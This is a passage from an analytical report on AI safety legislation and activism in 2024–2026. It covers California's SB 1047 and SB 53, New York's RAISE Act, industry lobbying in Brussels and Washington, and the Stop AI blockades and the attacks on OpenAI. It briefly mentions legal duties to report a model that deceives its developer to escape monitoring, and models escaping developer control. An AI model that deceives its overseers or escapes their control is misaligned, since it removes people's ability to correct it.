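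An analysis by the California Legislature lists SB 53's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also been among SB 1047's three sponsors. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
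|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it before training, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write, follow and publish it, with no deadline before training |
| Release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a summary of the risk assessments by the time of release |
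| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down promptly | No duty |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | Describe how outside assessors are used; no duty to hire an auditor |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| Oversight | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
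| Penalty | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |

The definition of an incident also became narrower. SB 1047 would have required a company to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury, so the report comes too late to prevent the first injury, though it may help prevent others.

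SB 53 contains some requirements that its predecessor lacked. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any risks from models they use only internally. A company may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it must report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring if this seriously increases that risk.

A company can now be fined for breaking its own published safety plan, so the commitment is no longer voluntary. But each company still writes its own plan. Legislators acknowledged in their findings that the major developers already published such plans but did not all report consistently. The law therefore probably changes least at the most careful labs, which may help explain why Anthropic endorsed it.

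### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. Like SB 1047, it prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its maximum penalties, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, matched those SB 1047 would have imposed on the cheapest model that bill covered.

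New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it soon afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul used this procedure to keep the state's law close to SB 53 (New York Law Journal, 2025). Her first proposal was a complete rewrite, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Talks seemed to have stalled before legislative leaders won back some of what she had removed. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026.

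| | As passed, June 2025 | Final version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Penalty | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
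| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the changes to penalties and coverage. The final act is stronger than California's SB 53 in some respects, since it gives companies three days rather than fifteen to report an incident and lets the new office write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

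Hochul's stated objection was that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That explains some of the changes, such as the clearer definitions, but not the cut in a penalty from $30 million to $3 million, since both amounts are equally specific. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The New York Law Journal likewise reports that companies pressed their views aggressively and led Hochul to soften the bill.

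SB 53 made this easier for the companies, because it gave Hochul a respectable model, already law in the state with the most labs. Campaigners had hoped that a Californian law would encourage other states to act, and it did, but in New York it also limited how far the governor was willing to go. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, likewise found that across the states the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

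### Money for and against the sponsors

In 2026 Bores and Wiener ran for Congress, and AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the races. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, investor Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi reported that it had spent $7.6 million against Bores through a subsidiary (*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026). The group said that it supported regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead.

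Bores, a former computer engineer, had left Palantir over its work on immigration enforcement. He warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Groups partly funded by Anthropic then spent more than $10 million supporting him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million.

Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). His loss is poor evidence that Leading the Future's money decided the race. On these figures, Bores had more outside money behind him than Leading the Future spent against him, and Lasher had strong local connections, having once worked for Jerrold Nadler, whose seat both men sought. The attacks may even have helped Bores by making him nationally known.

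In November, Wiener won Pelosi's old seat over a field that included Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Public First Action, a pro-regulation non-profit with substantial funding from Anthropic, had spent more than $3 million supporting him, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). His opponents criticised the money, and Wiener answered that the group had backed him because he was the first legislator in the country to pass AI regulation.

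This spending came after both legislatures had passed their bills, so it can't explain why they did. It is more likely to make legislators cautious about what they propose next, as Bores warned. Early evidence of this effect is weak, because Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in May 2026, while the campaign against Bores was under way. However, any bills that legislators decided not to introduce because of the spending can't be counted.

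### Which tactics left a trace

The lab employees' letter failed in its immediate aim when Newsom vetoed the bill within three weeks. His veto message didn't mention the letter. Unlike an employer, the governor had no reason to fear losing the signatories. They could offer him only their expertise, and he could consult other experts. The letter is therefore a counterexample to the prediction that insiders get further when many of them act together. Acting together seems to help mainly when whoever the insiders want to influence depends on them.

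Insider dissent did have some influence on SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which Wiener introduced nine months after OpenAI's exit agreements became public. A lab may not use a contract to stop its safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also give them a way to raise concerns anonymously within the company. These provisions meet some of the demands made by the right to warn signatories, but they don't protect people who go to the press. They are also narrower than those in SB 1047, which would have covered any employee who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. SB 53 gives that protection only to people whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

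The actors had more success on their own working conditions than on catastrophic risk. On 17 September 2024, twelve days before the veto, Newsom signed two bills that the actors' union had wanted, limiting the use of AI replicas of performers. Like the insiders' successes at OpenAI, these were specific concessions that required little of the labs.

The influence of public opinion is harder to trace. Campaigners urged supporters to phone the governor's office, and after the veto one sponsor, Economic Security California Action, complained in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had disregarded the voters. Calls and polls may have reassured legislators, who passed SB 1047 comfortably, but they did not stop the veto. This fits research showing that opinion rarely changes policy by itself, and few voters were likely to choose a governor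 based on this issue.

There is no good evidence that protest played any part. Newsom didn't mention any demonstration in his veto message, and in SB 53's findings the legislators credited the expert report and testimony at hearings. The main demand of the 2024 street protests, a halt to training, was also a poor match for the bills. Radicals who wanted a halt could have made SB 1047's sponsors look moderate, but the bill's opponents often called the sponsors themselves doomsayers.

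The campaign groups' most important contribution may have been SB 1047, even though Newsom vetoed it. He wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, and he recruited his experts on the day of the veto. Without the bill, he would have had no veto to soften by recruiting them, and Wiener would probably not have had their report to build on. Campaigners deserve much of the credit for California having a law at all, but the companies had more influence on how little it requires.

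### The laws at the end of 2026

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Federal law could still override both. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

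Congress has considered several bills that would override, or pre-empt, state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in July and limited pre-emption to the catastrophic risks that the bill itself covered, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. This change left state laws on privacy and child safety alone and won over some critics. It does much less to reassure the sponsors of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because those laws deal with catastrophic risk. A September draft by Senate negotiators would also have overridden state laws, but it would have let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington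 block unsafe models* (2026).

A federal law of that kind would restore some of what Newsom and Hochul removed, so campaigners could still gain even if it overrode the state laws. Peters, who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, now supports the FRONTIER Act, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Wiener opposes broad pre-emption and wants a strong federal regulator with mandatory testing, audits and a kill switch, several of which he had to give up in California. He takes his seat in Congress in January as a freshman, and in November he said Congress seemed unlikely to act before the end of the year.

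Outsiders can't yet tell how much SB 53 has changed what the labs do, because companies' incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must start sending the legislature yearly summaries of the reports in 2027.

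## Company lobbying in Brussels and Washington

The labs weakened the Californian and New York laws mainly by persuading the people who wrote or signed them. No campaign group has as much money, staff or access, so the companies' record is a useful benchmark for every other tactic. If even the companies often fail to get the law they want, a campaign group's failure doesn't necessarily mean it chose a bad tactic. Outsiders who beat the companies deserve close attention if the companies usually succeed.

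### What research on lobbying predicts

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists, is the best-known study of who wins lobbying fights in Washington. The researchers asked a sample of lobbyists what they had most recently worked on, which kept high-profile issues from dominating the results, and then followed the 98 issues they named for about four years. Policy did not change on roughly six in ten of them. The side with more money won only slightly more often than the side with less.

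Money mattered less than expected, partly because rich and poor groups often work on the same side. Existing policy also reflects what wealthy groups won in the past, so they mostly need to defend it. This is easier than changing it, because opponents of a new law only have to raise enough doubt at one stage, while its supporters have to get attention, agree on the wording and win at every stage.

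There are usually no rules for a new technology at first, which favours the companies. Once a state or the EU has passed a law, however, a company that dislikes it has to ask for a change.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of regulatory capture, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 sets of AI policy experts in early 2024. They define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academics in 10. Most interviewees feared that companies would bring about weak rules or none at all. Fewer worried about the textbook form of capture, in which big companies welcome heavy rules that keep smaller rivals out.

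Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and left out anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, but those people would hardly have reported capture more often. A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), drew on news coverage of large AI events. It identified 27 patterns of corporate influence familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Because the study relied on news articles, it is reasonable evidence of what companies attempt but poor evidence of whether they succeed.

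### What the companies spend in Washington

American law requires lobbyists to disclose their clients and spending every quarter. *Generative Influence*, a report by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the campaign group Public Citizen, counts 3,570 people who lobbied federal officials on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Companies and their trade associations did 82% of the hiring, while unions, universities and advocacy groups did the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce employed the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. These lobbyists also work on other subjects, so the figures overstate the effort that goes into AI.

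Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Specialist labs spend much less than the big technology companies. Meta spent $5.8 million on all its lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Anthropic had spent about $5.1 million since it began lobbying in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

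The labs are catching up in lobbying spending. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million respectively (Quartz, 2026). Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

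Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their data can't establish that. The filings list clients and subjects. They don't show what a client asked for or whether the client got it. Congress has also failed to pass measures that the companies wanted. Documents from Brussels show more clearly what one lab requested.

### What OpenAI asked for in Europe

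The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its strictest duties applied to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Lawmakers then had to decide how to treat general-purpose models, which a customer might use for a high-risk task such as hiring or a low-risk one such as writing birthday cards.

For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain the European Commission's documents on its dealings with OpenAI. Three OpenAI employees met officials in Brussels in June 2022. The officials recorded their concern that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September OpenAI sent a seven-page paper with more specific requests.

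| OpenAI's request in September 2022 | The AI Act as published in July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default | They are not high-risk by default, but a separate chapter regulates general-purpose models |
| Drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work | The amendment is gone, and providers must mark such output as AI-generated |
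| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Uses on the high-risk list are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they barely affect a decision, unless they profile people |
| Allow quick safety updates without a long official assessment | General-purpose models need no official approval before release; high-risk systems need a new assessment after a substantial change |

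The European Parliament had accepted much of this by June 2023, when it adopted its position for the last round of negotiations. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo after reading the paper.

The text closely matches what OpenAI requested, and the timing fits, but Google and Microsoft had been asking for much the same thing. They wanted the heaviest duties to apply to companies that used a model for a high-risk purpose, not to the model's maker. Some officials may have found that sensible. Industry as a whole therefore probably shaped the text, but OpenAI's own influence cannot be separated from that of the other companies.

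OpenAI also accepted some regulation in exchange. Parliament's version created a category of "foundation models", whose providers had to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose their use of copyrighted material. OpenAI told Perrigo it had supported the new category. Altman's public threat that May to leave Europe if OpenAI couldn't comply achieved much less, and he withdrew it within days.

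### The attempt to drop the model rules

The rules for foundation models nearly disappeared that autumn. Negotiators for Parliament, the Commission and the national governments had been moving towards a tiered system, with stricter duties for more powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed it under pressure from their own AI companies, according to Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm. The best known were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

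Euractiv (2023) reported that the three governments circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Companies would publish data sheets giving their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies. According to Agence Europe, the law itself would regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that leaving foundation models out of the law would be a historic failure. Negotiators reached a deal in December, and the governments approved it unanimously in February 2024.

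Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, the figure at which PauseAI wanted training to stop. Providers of such models must test them for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

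The three governments did get a code, but it helps companies comply with binding duties rather than replacing those duties. Open-source developers, including Mistral for many of its models, are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless their model poses a systemic risk. One researcher interviewed by Wei and colleagues described industry efforts to widen that exemption and to raise the computing threshold so it would cover fewer models.

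Companies and three of the EU's largest governments weakened the AI Act's rules for AI models but could not remove them. Stalling was riskier in Brussels than in Washington because the governments wanted an AI Act, and a deadlock over models could have stopped the whole law from passing. Parliament could also block a deal, and some of its leading negotiators had promised rules for AI models in their reply to the pause letter, so the letter may deserve a small share of the credit.

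### The code of practice and the delays

Independent experts, including Bengio, wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

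A company that follows the code still lacks full legal protection, because only official technical standards can create a presumption that it has complied. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

Companies had more success in delaying the rules for high-risk systems. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed its own delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and EU governments adopted it in 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744. Rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical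 devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The companies got most of the delay they wanted, but officials had a strong reason of their own to grant it. European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, so companies would have had to obey the rules without the technical standards meant to explain them. The first of these standards appeared only in October 2026.

Companies did not get a general retreat from regulation. The Omnibus left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged and added bans on AI tools that create nonconsensual sexual deepfakes or child abuse material (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, complained that Brussels had "only bought (itself) more time". The delay affects the labs mainly by changing what their business customers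 must do.

### Who stopped the ban on state laws

In the United States, large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz pushed for something more ambitious, a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that included the ban. In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband. This allowed it to stay in the budget bill, which needed only a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

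Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the ban on state AI regulation, as did 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors. Child safety groups campaigned against it, and so did Steve Bannon and other conservatives who distrust big technology companies. The industry was divided. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued in the New York Times that Congress should require transparency from AI companies instead of freezing state regulation, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

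The key senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where a 2024 law protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. On 29 June she agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions for child safety and for artists. Opponents attacked the exceptions as too weak. The next day she abandoned the deal, saying that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections, such as an online safety law for children. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing the ban.

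That margin exaggerates how strong the opposition was, because Cruz himself voted for the amendment once the deal had collapsed. The budget bill passed the same day by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, so Republican leaders could hardly risk losing votes over a side issue. A ban in a less fragile bill might have survived longer. Still, Blackburn changed her position within a day, citing one of the opponents' main arguments.

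The companies lost despite having more money. Baumgartner's findings help to explain why, since this time the companies were asking for change while the states were defending existing laws and their right to pass more. Governors and attorneys general were also protecting their own powers, and senators need their help at home, which gave the opponents an advantage that AI campaign groups lack. The opponents argued mostly about children, artists and states' rights, which fits the research finding that talking about extinction is a poor way to mobilise people.

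### Later attempts to override the states

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to pass the ban (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed again. President Trump then issued his executive order of 11 December, which gave a Justice Department task force the job of suing states and threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding.

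The order cannot repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to override state AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to replace state rules on AI development with one light national standard, but Congress has not enacted it. After three attempts and heavy lobbying, the companies that wanted to avoid state laws have an order that can deter states and threaten them with lawsuits, while California's SB 53 remains in force.

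### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had argued that states should be free to legislate until Congress passed a better law. In June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state rules unless lawmakers also passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). The company also proposed letting governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with fines based on worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

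On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A spokesperson said the bill would put the June proposals into effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

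Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court to block a model. The court would give no special weight to the judgement of the department or the outside evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 1047 and SB 53, noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports his objection and compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act introduced in July.

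The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both require outside evaluators to assess the labs, and both would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to have a licence, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves and let the labs pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would not let the Commerce Department set safety standards later. Hashim nevertheless found Anthropic's draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, on models that escape containment, and on AI systems that do AI research.

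Critics thought Anthropic was putting its own interests before its stated aims. Hashim suggested that the company feared giving officials a power they might use against it, because the Trump administration had already targeted it. Amodei later said that congressional offices had asked for the text, he had not read it himself, and his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

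Within four days of the leak, Anthropic promised to revise the part on state laws, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the promise to criticism from safety advocates, and the timing and the company's response make the link convincing. As with OpenAI's exit agreements, critics succeeded once they had a document to quote. They had particular influence over Anthropic because its reputation and part of its appeal to staff depend on people who care about safety. But a promise to rewrite one part of a draft is a small concession, and Anthropic made no firm commitment to change the court test or the rules for evaluators.

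### Why blocking a law is easier than passing one

A federal AI law has to get through committees, pass the House, usually win 60 votes in the Senate and then get the president's signature. Opponents can stop it at any one of these steps. Similarly, California's SB 1047 passed both chambers of the legislature, but the governor vetoed it.

Many members of the Congress elected in November 2026 want strict AI rules, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a president who prefers a light touch could still veto any such law. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of both chambers. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that welcomes this constraint.

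Companies that ask for new rules face the same obstacles. Altman and Amodei have published ambitious plans for governing AI, but Congress has long gotten stuck on technology issues such as privacy and social media, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026). In September 2026, sources told Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026) that only one AI safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027. Its sponsors were the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Despite that support, it has not become law.

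A fair comparison between tactics must therefore consider who was asking for change. A lab trying to defeat a bill has an easier task than protesters trying to win a pause, because the lab is defending the status quo. When labs have tried to get their own laws passed, their record has been much closer to the campaigners'.

The Senate's rejection of the ban on state AI laws in 2025 seems to have changed what the companies' allies ask for. The ban offered the states nothing in place of their laws, whereas the FRONTIER Act, the Senate negotiators' draft and Anthropic's draft all combined an override with federal safety rules. The sponsors had other reasons to include such rules, above all the summer's alarming incidents, but the first draft of the FRONTIER Act came out in June, before most of those incidents. By then, the ban's opponents had shown that Congress would not simply override state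 laws, so anyone who still wanted an override had to offer something in return.

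## Blockades at OpenAI, and the threats and attacks on AI companies

A few activists from Stop AI tried to shut down OpenAI in San Francisco while companies were negotiating over the wording of laws. The group wants a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence, according to *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025). Between October 2024 and February 2025, its members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested several of them.

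The blockades were peaceful, but in November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices over a threat that the authorities attributed to one of Stop AI's founders, and in April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. Research on radical flanks predicts that disruption and violence will affect moderate groups differently, and here both happened within 18 months.

### The blockades and the trial

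Stop AI was mostly a small group of people who had once shared a house in West Oakland, according to KQED. Guido Reichstadter, one of the founders, had left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign. Wynd Kaufmyn had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years.

On 22 February 2025, Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it with others. OpenAI called 911. The police told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors* (2026). The protesters refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so OpenAI must have lost very little working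 time. Levy reports that in an earlier action, three members chained themselves to the doors to stop employees from going to work.

Prosecutors charged Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and the other founder, Sam Kirchner, with misdemeanours. All three admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial for the publicity. Kaufmyn planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a worse harm. She said she believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. But a defendant normally has to show that the danger was immediate and that no lawful action would have averted it. That is difficult when other groups with the same fear are holding lawful protests and meeting legislators.

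The defence also wanted Altman to testify, and in November 2025 a member of the defence team handed him a subpoena onstage in San Francisco. A court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, testified as an expert witness.

Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. In June 2026 the jury convicted her on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She said she was surprised, given Russell's testimony. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed the first count because of First Amendment free speech problems. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's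 headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

### What the blockades changed

Reichstadter said that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world", but local reporting suggests a more modest reach. Stop AI held a press conference with about 20 supporters just before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came in response to the press release. The subpoena made national news nine months after the last blockade, but the story was about a chief executive surprised on stage. Kaufmyn was in the news again when she went to jail in August 2026. International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) called her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, although Reichstadter had spent time in the county jail the previous December, accused of breaking a court order to stay away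 from OpenAI.

The coverage partly fits the prediction that blockades would win quick attention, mostly for the protesters. It did focus on the protesters, but most of it came late, and it followed the subpoena, the jail term and a founder's disappearance more than the blockades themselves.

The blockades don't seem to have reached the second rung of the ladder, a public statement. OpenAI didn't respond to KQED's requests for comment, and Altman's lawyer declined to speak. A company involved in a criminal case has good reason to stay quiet, so its silence doesn't prove that managers never discussed the protests. But even an acknowledgement of the danger would have been weak evidence of the protests' influence, because Altman had already described superhuman AI in 2015 as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*.

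OpenAI also made no promise or change in conduct that matched what Stop AI wanted. Sixteen days after the February blockade, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, spoke at the opening of the company's new headquarters. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban on superintelligence left little room for a partial concession. OpenAI could hardly accept the ban without giving up its main aim, whereas changing its exit agreements had been much easier.

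The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, gave the clearest response of any elected official. She said the verdict rejected the notion that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end". There is no sign that the blockades persuaded any legislator to take up the ban. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was turning from AI executives to City Hall, because it was up to legislators to stop the companies. She hoped to win over Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knew from City College. Stop AI would have had less reason to change targets if it thought its pressure on OpenAI was working.

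Other activists have since used similar tactics against OpenAI. In August 2026, 13 students occupied its Washington office for two hours before they were removed, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). The occupation does not show that Stop AI inspired the students.

### The lockdown of November 2025

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that people had called the police that day to say that Kirchner, then 27, had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". The same day, Kirchner missed a court hearing over the blockades, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest for failing to appear.

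Much of the public information about the episode comes from Stop AI. The group said that Kirchner had assaulted another member and made statements renouncing nonviolence, and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Transformer reported that Stop AI had warned the authorities and the companies. The group also said it knew of no specific threat, which is hard to reconcile with what the callers told police. Kirchner posted that he no longer belonged to Stop AI. He was still missing in April 2026, so no court had tested the allegations.

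Kirchner helped found Stop AI, but nobody has produced evidence that the group planned or approved any violence, and its members reported him. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded, but Transformer reported that PauseAI had organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024.

### The attacks of April 2026

At about 4 am on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco, starting a small fire. Less than an hour later, a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt at either place. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors accuse him of both acts.

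Prosecutors say officers found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning" on him. The document advocated killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). He faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, and state charges including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard.

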